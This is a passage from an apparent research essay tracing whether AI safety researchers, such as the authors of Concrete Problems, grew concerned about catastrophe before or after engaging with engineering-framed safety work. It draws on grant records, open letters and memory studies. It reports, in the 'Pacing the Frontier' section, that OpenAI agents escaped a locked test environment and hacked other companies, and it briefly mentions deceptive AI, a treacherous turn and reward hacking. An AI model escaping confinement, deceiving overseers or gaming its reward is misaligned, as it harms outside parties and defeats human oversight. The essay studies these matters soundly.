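By 2015 Karnofsky was investigating AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that came out of GiveWell, and Amodei and Steinhardt were its main advisers on the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records what the two advisers thought before *Concrete Problems*. It is undated, but it calls the start of 2015 "the beginning of the year" and gives Amodei's employer as Baidu, which he left before he wrote *Concrete Problems*.

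Steinhardt had warned that as people hand more tasks to opaque automated systems, they "may lose the ability to meaningfully understand or intervene". He thought that if such systems took over the functions of a government or ran an economy, humans could lose their sovereignty. This concern, which does not involve the smiling-faces scenario, comes close to the permanent loss of human control in the definition of catastrophic concern.

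Amodei worried that an advanced AI might run a country's military operations and that a rival country that saw this coming might feel driven to act first, which could undermine nuclear deterrence. He suggested to Open Philanthropy that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. He also reviewed and approved a paragraph in which the organisation judged dangers of this kind potentially as important as losing control of an AI. His approval makes that paragraph better evidence of his views than anything in the edited 2013 transcript. A nuclear war started by AI would surely count as harm on a similar scale to extinction or loss of control, but someone who looked only for statements about rogue superintelligence would miss this worry and might classify him as unconcerned.

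Open Philanthropy also listed the research that the two advisers recommended:

- teaching algorithms to learn people's values, so that nobody has to write the values down
- getting systems to recognise when they are likely to be wrong
- making their decisions easier for people to understand
- making them more robust to changes of context
- improving their user interfaces

Open Philanthropy presented this list as a way to reduce the risks from advanced AI, including loss of control, a few pages after a discussion of human extinction. Yet every item except the first could describe an improvement to a speech recogniser, and the last could apply to machines without any AI. Amodei and Steinhardt had also approved a paragraph arguing that much of the research on long-term problems might overlap with research on short-term ones, so the work could be useful even if it did nothing about the long-term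 problems.

### 2016: two explanations of the same paper

On 22 June 2016, the week the paper by Amodei and colleagues came out, Karnofsky recommended it to any Open Philanthropy reader who wanted to know how tractable it was to reduce potential risks from advanced AI. He wrote that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. Anyone who read his note that week could see that a funder worried about catastrophe knew most of the authors and considered their list relevant to that worry.

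In August, Amodei explained how he had become interested in AI safety, with a different emphasis, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). He had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, where a system trained on clear American speech handled it very well but did worse with accents or background noise. At Google he saw the consequences of such failures when a photo application labelled people of colour as gorillas. He then turned to reinforcement learning, where systems act on the world directly and can do more harm. "That's kind of where my interest in AI safety started," he said, adding that the stakes would rise as systems became more powerful.

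A transcript from 2013 shows Amodei arguing with Yudkowsky about world-ending AI while he was still in biophysics, before he had a job in machine learning. So he was not simply another Ben, a technical researcher whom engineering faults had led to larger worries, though the answer above could suggest that if read alone. Later in the interview, he told Conn that he had known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a while and found it thought-provoking.

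Working on the speech recogniser may still have influenced Amodei. In 2013 he had observed that nobody could see exactly how perceptual systems classified things, and had doubted that an AI built with such methods would necessarily be dangerous. In 2016 his first examples of why safety mattered were perceptual systems that failed without warning. The two statements are compatible, because the first was about the end of the world and the second was about embarrassing or harmful mistakes. But it is also quite possible that working with real systems led him from debating Friendly AI to wanting to spend his time on safety. Engineering experience would then have changed a man who already knew the catastrophic argument, and neither "convert" nor "prior concern" describes that very well.

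Amodei also told Conn that his difference from people who worried about the long term was "more tactical". He wanted problems he could test on existing systems, because a researcher who tests an idea finds out which parts of it are wrong. He thought we might face the extreme scenarios eventually, and was glad that someone was thinking about them. If side effects or reward hacking occurred in a system more powerful than people, he said, the result would be something like the scenarios Bostrom described. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute, a group set up to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). Its audience would hardly have objected to more alarm, so it is less likely that Amodei was playing down his fears to suit his listeners.

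### The six authors, one by one

The evidence that Amodei was already concerned about catastrophe is strong from 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy about the danger to nuclear deterrence and advised it on how to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The evidence for 2013 is ambiguous, for the reasons already given.

The evidence of Steinhardt's earlier concern is strong from January 2014. He called the problem really important and thought researchers were ready to start on part of it, and his view did not depend on disaster being likely. The warning about loss of sovereignty leaves little doubt about which problem he meant.

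Paul Christiano plainly had prior concern, and the earliest sign of it among the six is his. When Karnofsky asked in October 2013 what Christiano was doing, Muehlhauser replied that Christiano was developing mathematics from a November 2012 workshop and preparing a journal article on it. Open Philanthropy also records Yudkowsky criticising Christiano's proposal for working out what people really want, which was to have an AI predict what a person in a room would think after a hundred years. The proposal suggests an interest in Friendly AI, whereas a mathematician might attend a workshop just for the mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) gives more direct evidence. Christiano believed that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that AI might also help against other existential risks, so he was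 very unsure of the overall effect. He expected that a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risks by entering the field.

The evidence that Chris Olah was already worried about catastrophe is weak. Open Philanthropy spoke to him, Amodei and Steinhardt about areas of machine learning research, applications, problems within the field and goals that other funders neglected. He could have discussed all of these without having any view about catastrophe. Olah may well be one of Karnofsky's four unnamed advisers, along with Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano, but someone can advise a foundation on machine learning without sharing its fears.

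None of these documents contains a view of John Schulman's or Dan Mané's from before June 2016. Amodei told Conn that all the authors had "the same general perspective and vision on the paper", but the six could have agreed about the paper and still disagreed about extinction. The documents also come mostly from MIRI and Open Philanthropy, so a worried researcher who talked to neither would not appear in them. Schulman's and Mané's earlier views should therefore count as unknown rather than as evidence that they were unconcerned.

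| Author | Earliest sign before June 2016 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | MIRI workshop, November 2012; discusses existential risk, May 2015 | Strong |
| Amodei | Debate with MIRI, October 2013; warning about nuclear deterrence, 2015 | Ambiguous for 2013, strong for 2015 |
| Steinhardt | Debate with MIRI, October 2013; calls the problem "really important", January 2014 | Moderate for 2013, strong from 2014 |
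| Olah | No dated statement; possibly an adviser to Open Philanthropy | Weak |
| Schulman | None found | Unknown |
| Mané | None found | Unknown |

At least three of the six authors had prior concern, then, and possibly all of them.

### How the authors later explained the paper

Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. In a conversation among its co-founders years after the paper, one of them called the paper "almost a kind of political project", because many people at the time did not take safety seriously. He said the aim was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He had spoken to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He no longer thought the paper had chosen the right problems, and preferred to see it as an exercise in building consensus.

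In a fuller transcript on Coconote, one of the founders gave a less political account. He recalled that he and "Chris", evidently Olah, were both at Google, and that he was trying to put off some other project. People usually discussed AI safety in very abstract terms, and the two wondered whether they could ground it in the machine learning of the day, so they wrote down some open problems.

Both accounts could be accurate. The first ideas may have come from curiosity and procrastination, and the politics may have started when the authors wanted Google to publish. Anyone who asks 20 colleagues for support will hear what makes them uncomfortable and may adjust the text, so people other than the authors may be responsible for some of the paper's restraint about superintelligence. But the founders were looking back after starting a company built around AI safety, in a field their paper had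 helped to make respectable, and they may remember as a plan what was mostly an opportunity.

### Hendrycks and the unspoken risk

Dan Hendrycks was much more explicit about his own agenda, and he was so at the time. He and his co-authors published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in 2021 for machine learning researchers. He explained the paper's wording in the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers follow research on keeping advanced AI under control. He and his co-authors had avoided phrases such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle most intellectual tasks) so as not to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they had also kept existential risks implicit, only hinted at them, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead.

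Hendrycks then went through the problems and added what the paper had left out. The paper presented anomaly detection, for example, as a way for a system to notice unusual inputs or malicious users. He told the newsletter's readers that it was indispensable for detecting engineered microbes, AI systems that deceive people and AI systems that have gone rogue. He said that making models honest would help to avoid a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. He also said he would have enjoyed discussing these connections at length in the paper.

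Hendrycks chose an engineering framing partly because he wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and believed that an agenda devoted to AGI would never attract that many. He planned to win them over by offering interesting problems and making safety work prestigious, rather than by using philosophical arguments. This is strategic framing by the definition used here, and Hendrycks himself described both the audience and the reasons he had withheld from it.

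Still, he wrote the comment for readers of the Alignment Newsletter, who were likely to ask what adversarial robustness or cybersecurity had to do with existential risk, so he had a motive to emphasise the connection. He might have told a more sceptical group more about the ordinary benefits. His remark that he had begun planning the paper's contents five years earlier is harder to attribute to his audience, since it suggests a long-standing interest in the problems themselves. It does not show whether he had already decided in 2016 to keep existential risk in the background.

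### Was *Concrete Problems* strategic too?

Hendrycks's motives should not be attributed to *Concrete Problems*, which had different authors and appeared five years earlier. But the earlier paper's own record makes it likely that at least some of its authors chose the presentation partly for its effect on other researchers. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano had wider reasons for their interest in safety than the paper gave. Steinhardt had recommended the framing in 2014 because researchers would find it more persuasive, and one of Anthropic's founders later described a deliberate effort to win support.

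The strategy probably did not extend to the choice of problems, because Amodei and Steinhardt had recommended similar ones to Open Philanthropy: calibration, robustness and learning from people. Open Philanthropy was already convinced. Its staff had read *Superintelligence*, had been discussing the subject with MIRI for years, and would have listened to a proposal for research on superintelligent agents. If the topics had been chosen to attract sceptical engineers, the two men would have had no reason to recommend them to this funder.

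The omissions in *Concrete Problems* are harder to judge. Amodei had a reason for omitting superintelligence whoever the audience was, because nobody could yet run an experiment on it. He said much the same in private a year later, in a conversation for a project on the risk from superintelligence, which jefftk (2017) summarises in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. jefftk described Amodei as concerned about AI risk, and reported his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems and that researchers can approach it like any other work in machine learning. Someone who believed this could write *Concrete Problems* without suppressing anything he thought important to the research.

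An author who was worried about catastrophe may also have had other reasons for recommending safety research, just as a doctor who fears a pandemic can sincerely recommend washing hands to prevent colds. Steinhardt found Yudkowsky's example implausible and rejected several of MIRI's premises, but still thought the problem really important. A paper that argued from superintelligence would therefore have misrepresented him more than the one he signed. For him the engineering framing was both more persuasive and closer to what he believed, and we cannot tell from the published text which advantage made him choose it.

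The charge of concealment is even weaker. *Concrete Problems* cites Bostrom, Karnofsky publicly connected the paper with risks from advanced AI the week it appeared, and Amodei discussed the connection in an interview ten weeks later. Hendrycks also explained himself publicly, in a newsletter, though the researchers he hoped to reach were probably the least likely to read it.

### From authors to readers

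The authors' beliefs don't establish whether their readers changed their minds. Even if all six had been terrified of extinction since 2012, readers would have seen the same examples of vases and wet mops. The share of sceptical readers who later became concerned, and therefore *p*₁ − *p*₀, would have been the same unless those readers knew something about the authors that was not in the paper. The problems could also have alarmed a reader who tried and failed to solve them, even if none of the six had ever thought about catastrophe.

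The authors could also have influenced people who came to work with them. Amodei told Conn that since he had joined OpenAI, a number of people had approached him because they wanted to work on these topics. Suppose one of them joined his team as a sceptic and was worried about catastrophe two years later. The technical problems might have changed the sceptic's mind, or it might have been two years of conversations with Amodei, who had debated Yudkowsky. If it was the conversations, the paper changed the sceptic's mind only by leading to the job, as in Ben's case.

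The people who wrote the agendas can also distort a count of converts directly. Amodei had published engineering work on safety and was openly concerned about AI risk by 2017, so a researcher who started from publications might count him as someone the engineering framing converted. It cannot have converted him, because he helped devise it. The agenda writers are easy to exclude from the count, but other people who had sat in on such arguments before 2016 are harder to exclude because most of those arguments were not transcribed.

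Not everyone who favoured the framing needed it to change beliefs. Muehlhauser wanted research talent and saw the lack of concern among recruits as a separate problem. Hendrycks wanted safer systems, and asked his colleagues to welcome very able researchers who did not subscribe to effective altruism. If Elif made models more robust and never worried about extinction, he would presumably count her as a success. But he also hoped the framing would prepare researchers to worry about catastrophe. He wrote that if machine learning researchers did not learn to deal with existing risks, it would be harder to get them to deal with unfamiliar and unprecedented ones. He offered no evidence for this prediction.

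Amodei told Conn that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worry about superintelligence, had praised the authors in the press as "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei attributed the praise to the paper's concreteness, since sceptics like Etzioni had wondered how anyone could work on such a vague danger. If Amodei was right, the framing had removed one of Etzioni's objections. It had not converted him, since he still drew a sceptical conclusion from his poll of AI researchers later that year.

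## Signed letters and accounts of changed minds

Oren Etzioni signed an open letter on AI safety in 2015, as did Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he was still a sceptic in 2016. Counting everyone who signed it as worried about catastrophe would wrongly include him. Researchers have since signed letters with more alarming wording, and a few have publicly described how they changed their minds. These records are easy to find and usually dated, but signers agree to someone else's wording, and people explaining a change of mind usually rely on memory.

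### What signers agreed to in 2015

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want them to do. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The institute's website dates the letter to October 2015, but CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced it on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). That was seventeen months before *Concrete Problems*. The more than 8,000 signers included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

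The letter came with a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) discussed near-term work first, such as the effect of automation on wages, liability for self-driving cars and proofs that software meets its specification. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again. *Concrete Problems* would call this reward hacking. They discussed AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks only afterwards. They argued that a non-negligible chance of building it was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure a house that probably won't burn down.

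So the letter was an early example of the engineering framing, which makes baselines harder to find. A researcher who signed it in January 2015 had already encountered the framing, so a record of her views from early 2016 might come too late to show what she thought before.

Open Philanthropy was unsure how many signers thought they were supporting research on loss of control, one of many issues raised in the accompanying document. If they did think so, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, signing without a disclaimer suggested that they hadn't engaged with the question, which Open Philanthropy also considered a reason for concern because the people best placed to examine the danger might not be examining it. This argument may persuade a funder, but it applies whatever the signers believed, so it doesn't show what they believed.

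### The pause letter, and why people signed it

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), lists four dangers: machines might flood the world with propaganda, take over all the jobs, outnumber and replace people, or cause "loss of control of our civilization". The letter's first note cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper on the harms of existing language models, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. People with very different worries could therefore sign. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute acknowledged that not all signers fully agreed with it, and that someone had maliciously added false names to an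 early version of the list.

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signers to ask for their reasons for *Why They're Worried* (2023). They contacted the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. Thirty-seven (26 per cent) responded, 21 in person and the others through an online form. The study was a course paper without peer review, though all the interviewees approved the account of their views.

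Almost none of these signers had expected a real six-month pause. They wanted to give developers an excuse for caution, get regulators to act sooner or draw public attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not envisage the letter's apocalyptic scenario. They talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, an exception, worried most about existential risk and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

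Some signers gave reasons that would have fitted in *Concrete Problems*. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, pointed out that a system will optimise whatever objective its designers specify, and that they cannot know beforehand what the result will be. He also compared AI unfavourably with civil engineering, where engineers don't build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out. The roboticist Alan Winfield called the industry's approach "just bad engineering". Someone could make any of these criticisms without believing that AI could end civilisation.

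Joe Kwon's case shows how easily a signature can mislead. He worked on making models behave as expected in novel situations, which is close to the problem of distributional shift. Struckman and Kupiec contrast his priorities with Koppel's and report that he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and regulation even if the moratorium failed. Like the convert Ben, he has a public record of robustness research and a signed warning, but his stated reasons would suit the unworried Elif equally well.

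Struckman and Kupiec do not say how many people make up their "large majority". A person who does not foresee an apocalypse may still think the risk of one is non-negligible. Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming and insisted only that present dangers should come first. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robot learning, feared that AI might help people make toxic agents that could kill large numbers, and thought developers might have only one chance to get something right. He may well have been concerned about catastrophe, even though most of his examples were about fraud, unemployment and damage to democracy.

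The people sampled may have been more or less worried than signers as a whole. The institute had personally approached many of the early signers, who may have been more worried than the tens of thousands who signed later. But people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves to two students. On the forms, signers indicated how far they agreed that a moratorium was necessary, that general AI was likely within a lifetime, and that accidental misalignment was a greater concern than malicious use. The forms had no questions about the probability of extinction or the signer's earlier views, so they could not have identified converts even if all 143 people had replied.

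### The statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, took the opposite approach in May 2023. It published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody could reasonably sign it out of concern about job losses alone. The statement also comes close to both halves of catastrophic concern, since it implies that the risk is large enough to matter and that people should act on it now.

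If we had to classify someone's beliefs in 2023 by a single signature, this would be the one to use, though it is an imperfect measure. The sentence gives no probability, and an executive might sign it to make his products sound powerful. Someone might also agree that governments should make preventing extinction a priority and still doubt that technical researchers can do much about it yet.

It is much weaker evidence of when the signers came to hold those beliefs. In *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, Hendrycks told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. These leaders were disclosing an existing concern, as David did.

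### "Pacing the Frontier"

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They warned that AI which automates AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such progress if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

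The statement's vagueness helped attract signers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, a blog post by thezvi that strongly supports the statement, argues that it was right to let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that "address emerging risks" could refer either to current models breaking out of test environments or to future machines replacing humanity. A campaigner may want signatures from people with either concern, but an investigator then can't tell which concern a signer had.

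Some signers added their own reasons. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood on the day of publication, with 1,134 signers and 70 public comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer at Google feared that a badly designed attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any such attempt to be properly planned. Francesca Surraco, also at Anthropic, listed risks to safety, labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. Of these four comments, only Edwards-Appell's is enough by itself to classify its writer as concerned about catastrophe.

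A few commenters also hinted at what had alarmed them. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had come as a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Stephanie Chan, after a decade in the field, said the technology kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. Walker Smith at Meta called the escape of OpenAI's agents a clear warning. These people were reacting to progress or to a particular event, as Chloe was when she tried GPT-3.

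Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with three others, also signed. Schulman commented that the statement helped establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination as automated research speeds up progress. His comment does not show whether he was already worried when he helped write the paper.

| Letter | What signers supported | Dangers named | What a signature alone reveals about catastrophic concern |
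|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on robust and beneficial AI | Unspecified "pitfalls" | Almost nothing |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | Propaganda, job losses, replacement by machines, loss of control | Little, unless the signer gives reasons |
| May 2023 | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Extinction | Much about belief on that date |
| July 2026 | Developing tools to slow AI progress if necessary | Progress beyond human understanding or control | Some, but the wording covers milder worries |

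Later campaigns for a particular policy share the pause letter's weakness. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that over 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence. Some signers may fear extinction, and others may object to a few companies making everyone else's work worthless.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence of what a researcher believes. Someone who fears extinction may not have signed because they dislike the comparison with nuclear war, distrust the organisers or never heard of the letter. Even the clearest signature doesn't show that a researcher changed their mind unless we also know what they believed before.

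### Changes of mind with a dated before and after

Hinton made both kinds of statement. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between Hinton and Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. He also observed that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He admitted that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

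In May 2023 Hinton left Google. He told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but that the abilities of the latest language models had changed his mind. In 2015 he had already accepted something like the first half of catastrophic concern, that advanced AI might do enormous harm, although his departure is usually told as the story of a man who suddenly became afraid of his own invention. By 2023 he believed that advanced AI might arrive soon, which made the problem urgent. He may also have concealed his views for a short time, since Metz reported that he had not wanted to criticise Google publicly until he had left.

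Bengio's change was larger. In a January 2016 *MIT Technology Review* interview headlined "Will Machines Eliminate Us?", he said that people who feared this misunderstood the state of the field. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or even centuries away, might come within two decades or possibly a few years, and that losing control of it could be catastrophic. He too attributed his change of mind to recent progress in language models. He has also written that he knew the arguments about AI risk well before then but did not take them seriously enough, partly because researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm. He and Hinton had both signed the 2015 letter, a year before Bengio dismissed the danger in the interview.

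Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, is a closer example of the change that the engineering framing was supposed to produce. In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that superintelligent AI was possible within a century but less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that it was no reason to neglect war, poverty or climate change. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a lecture that November, he said he had known Yudkowsky's arguments for many years but had not seen what anyone could do about them. He said this had changed because researchers now had real systems to study and could test their ideas by experiment.

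Amodei had told his interviewer much the same in 2016. But Aaronson did not credit *Concrete Problems* or any other agenda, and the language models and image generators that impressed him did not exist when the paper came out. His account fits the idea that workable problems can turn a distant worry into a reason to act, but it gives no reason to think that a list of such problems would have been enough in 2016.

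Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist who has worked on cryptography, is harder to classify. In November 2022, he and Ben Edelman argued in an essay that AI would not take over the world through superior long-term planning, because the world is too unpredictable for such planning to bring much advantage. In January 2025, while working on safety at OpenAI, he published *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. The first thought was that the problem would not solve itself, and the last was that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He was clearly spending more of his time on safety, but he still rejected the idea that one badly designed system would mean the end of humanity, so it would be generous to call this a conversion. In July 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier", which is compatible with either essay.

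None of these four came from robustness research or another branch of practical safety engineering, where the framing should have had the most effect. Samuel Bowman, who built widely used tests of language understanding, comes closer. In October 2022 he published an essay urging other language researchers to engage with AI safety. But he had already warned in a 2021 paper that playing down the abilities of language models could leave people unprepared for the enormous effects of later systems, so a baseline for his earlier views would have to predate that paper. No clear pair of statements from before and after a change has turned up for Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking defences against adversarial inputs, or Roger Grosse, who studies how neural networks learn.

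The researchers whose views are best documented are senior scientists. Journalists asked Hinton and Bengio about killer machines because they were famous, whereas a graduate student working on robustness in 2016 had no reason to publish an opinion on extinction. The senior scientists already had their own research programmes and were unlikely to change their minds because of an introductory paper. None of them credits the engineering framing, but this is only weak evidence about the students it was written for.

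### What people remember of their old opinions

Without an early record, an investigator could ask researchers what they used to think. George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested how well this works in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). They asked high school students for their opinions on a range of issues, including busing to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into small discussion groups. Each group included a confederate of the experimenters with prepared, persuasive arguments for the other side. Afterwards the students gave their opinions again and tried to recall their original answers. The experimenters reminded them that they still had the original answers and would check the students' recall against them.

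The arguments changed the students' opinions and also their memories of what they had thought before. Those who had opposed busing remembered being much more favourable to it than they had been, and those who had supported it remembered, on average, being against it. Students in a control group, which had no discussion, recalled their first answers accurately. The students who had changed their minds mostly did not notice, and thought the discussion had only broadened their understanding or confirmed what they already believed.

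If safety researchers behave in the same way, some converts will sincerely report that they were always worried. In the worked example, 20 of 60 unconcerned entrants became concerned, and 15 of them would have done so without the framing. Suppose that 5 of the 20 misremember their earlier view. An investigator who relies on their memories will find 15 changes among 55 people. If one in four of those 55 would have become concerned anyway, that accounts for 13.75 of the changes, so the investigator credits the framing with 1.25 conversions when it produced 5. Each forgotten change lowers the estimate by 0.75 conversions, the same amount by which each unrecorded prior concern raises it.

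The experiment shows that people can forget within days that their views have changed, even when they know that someone will check their answers. But teenagers discussing busing over a week are not a close match for scientists discussing their own field over ten years. A researcher who once mocked talk of extinction in front of colleagues may remember it very well.

Memory can also exaggerate change. Michael Ross argued in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989) that people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now and asking whether they are likely to have changed. People who expect stability remember too little change, like the students in the busing experiment, and people who expect to have changed remember too much. Ross cites an earlier study he ran with Michael Conway, of students who wanted to improve their study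 skills. Those who took a course, which did not improve their grades, later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while those on a waiting list did not.

A researcher who sees her three years of work on reward hacking as an awakening may likewise exaggerate how sceptical she was at the start. If she was already fairly worried then, an investigator will wrongly count her as a convert and overestimate how many researchers changed their minds. The two errors may not cancel out, because which one occurs depends on what people believe about their own lives, and nobody has measured that among safety researchers.

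Colleagues influence these stories too. James Beckford interviewed Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain for *Accounting for Conversion* (1978) and noticed that their accounts of joining resembled one another. They described gradually coming to understand through study guided by the movement, and rarely described a sudden revelation. The movement itself taught that people come to the truth this way. Beckford concluded that such accounts show what members have learned to regard as a proper conversion, and that researchers should not treat them as simple reports of what happened.

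Researchers' accounts of how their views developed may be influenced by what their audience admires. Among people who admire those who change their minds in response to evidence, a researcher will be tempted to present himself as a former sceptic whom the technical results won over. This makes conversions look more common, and may credit the engineering framing with a change that a persuasive friend brought about. Among people who admire early foresight, he may stress that he was uneasy from the beginning, which makes conversions look rarer. We can use the dated statements by Hinton and Bengio to check whether they changed their minds, but we have only their own explanations of why.

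### Telling disclosure from conversion

The errors so far have been honest, but people also hide their opinions deliberately. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

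In Kuran's example, each of ten people will openly oppose the government once a large enough share of the ten already does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests regardless, but that makes only 10 per cent, so nobody follows. If a bad experience lowers one of the 20s to 10, that person joins in, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third. The third brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Eight people have then changed sides in public, although only one has changed privately, and only slightly.

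Public concern about AI may have spread in this way in 2023. Hinton left Google at the start of May, and the statement on extinction, signed by many prominent researchers, appeared later that month. Some of the signers may have been newly persuaded, but others may already have been concerned and waiting to speak until they would not be alone. An investigator who dates each person's concern from their first public statement will count the second group as converts and overestimate how many researchers changed their minds.

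There is evidence that AI researchers hide their concerns. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing worries outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. On the first day, akrolsmir recorded 1,134 signers of "Pacing the Frontier", of whom 267, almost one in four, withheld their names. Some of them may value their privacy. But if all 267 stated the same view under their own names in 2028, once it was safe, the field would appear to have gained 267 worried researchers.

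Pressure can also lead people to express concern they don't have. Of the same 1,134 signers, 533 worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed publicly. An employee there who cares only about everyday reliability might sign to please her colleagues, and an investigator who trusted her signature would count another conversion that never happened.

To distinguish disclosure from conversion, an investigator needs a private record from before the public change. An email from 2012 in which David tells a friend that he fears a catastrophe would show that he was disclosing an earlier concern. For Ben, the investigator needs private evidence of scepticism. If he told a sceptical supervisor in 2016 that talk of extinction was science fiction, he might have been trying to fit in. He probably meant it if he said the same to Anna, who would have welcomed his agreement. For a larger group, a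 confidential questionnaire could provide this evidence, provided that someone outside the researchers' companies kept the names and put the same questions to the same people several years later.

Evidence of what researchers used to think has to come from records made at the time. Kuran pointed out that after a revolution, many people who had been content with the old government claim they always secretly opposed it, because saying so now benefits them. If worry about AI becomes respectable enough, some researchers who gave it no thought in 2016 will have a reason to claim that they did.

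## Who paid, and what a grant reveals about belief

Grant applications are dated, and in many of them researchers explain why their work matters. From 2015, several programmes offered machine learning researchers grants for safety research, and some of the money came from people who feared a catastrophe. Accepting a grant is not enough to show that a researcher shared that fear or later came to share it.

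A funder and a grantee can have different motives. A foundation that fears extinction might pay a researcher to stop warehouse robots from breaking things because it hopes her methods will one day help to control far more capable machines. She might accept because she wants the robots to stop breaking things. Sometimes the funder's motive is also unclear. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, to the founders of DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI. Thiel became its first investor, so he funded both warnings about the technology and an attempt to build it.

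Researchers also describe their existing work in terms that will attract money. Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists in Germany and Australia for *The Art of Getting Funded* (2006), and found that one way they coped with scarce money was to relabel existing research to suit a funder. Someone who has spent ten years teaching medical scanners to recognise unfamiliar images can truthfully describe this as research on distributional shift and apply for a safety grant. She will look like an entrant to the field, although her topic and her views are the same as before.

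### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition

In January 2015, the month of its open letter, the Future of Life Institute announced a $10 million research programme funded by Elon Musk. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million of this to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions, for projects of up to three years. Independent researchers could also apply, according to the institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted people to move into it from elsewhere.

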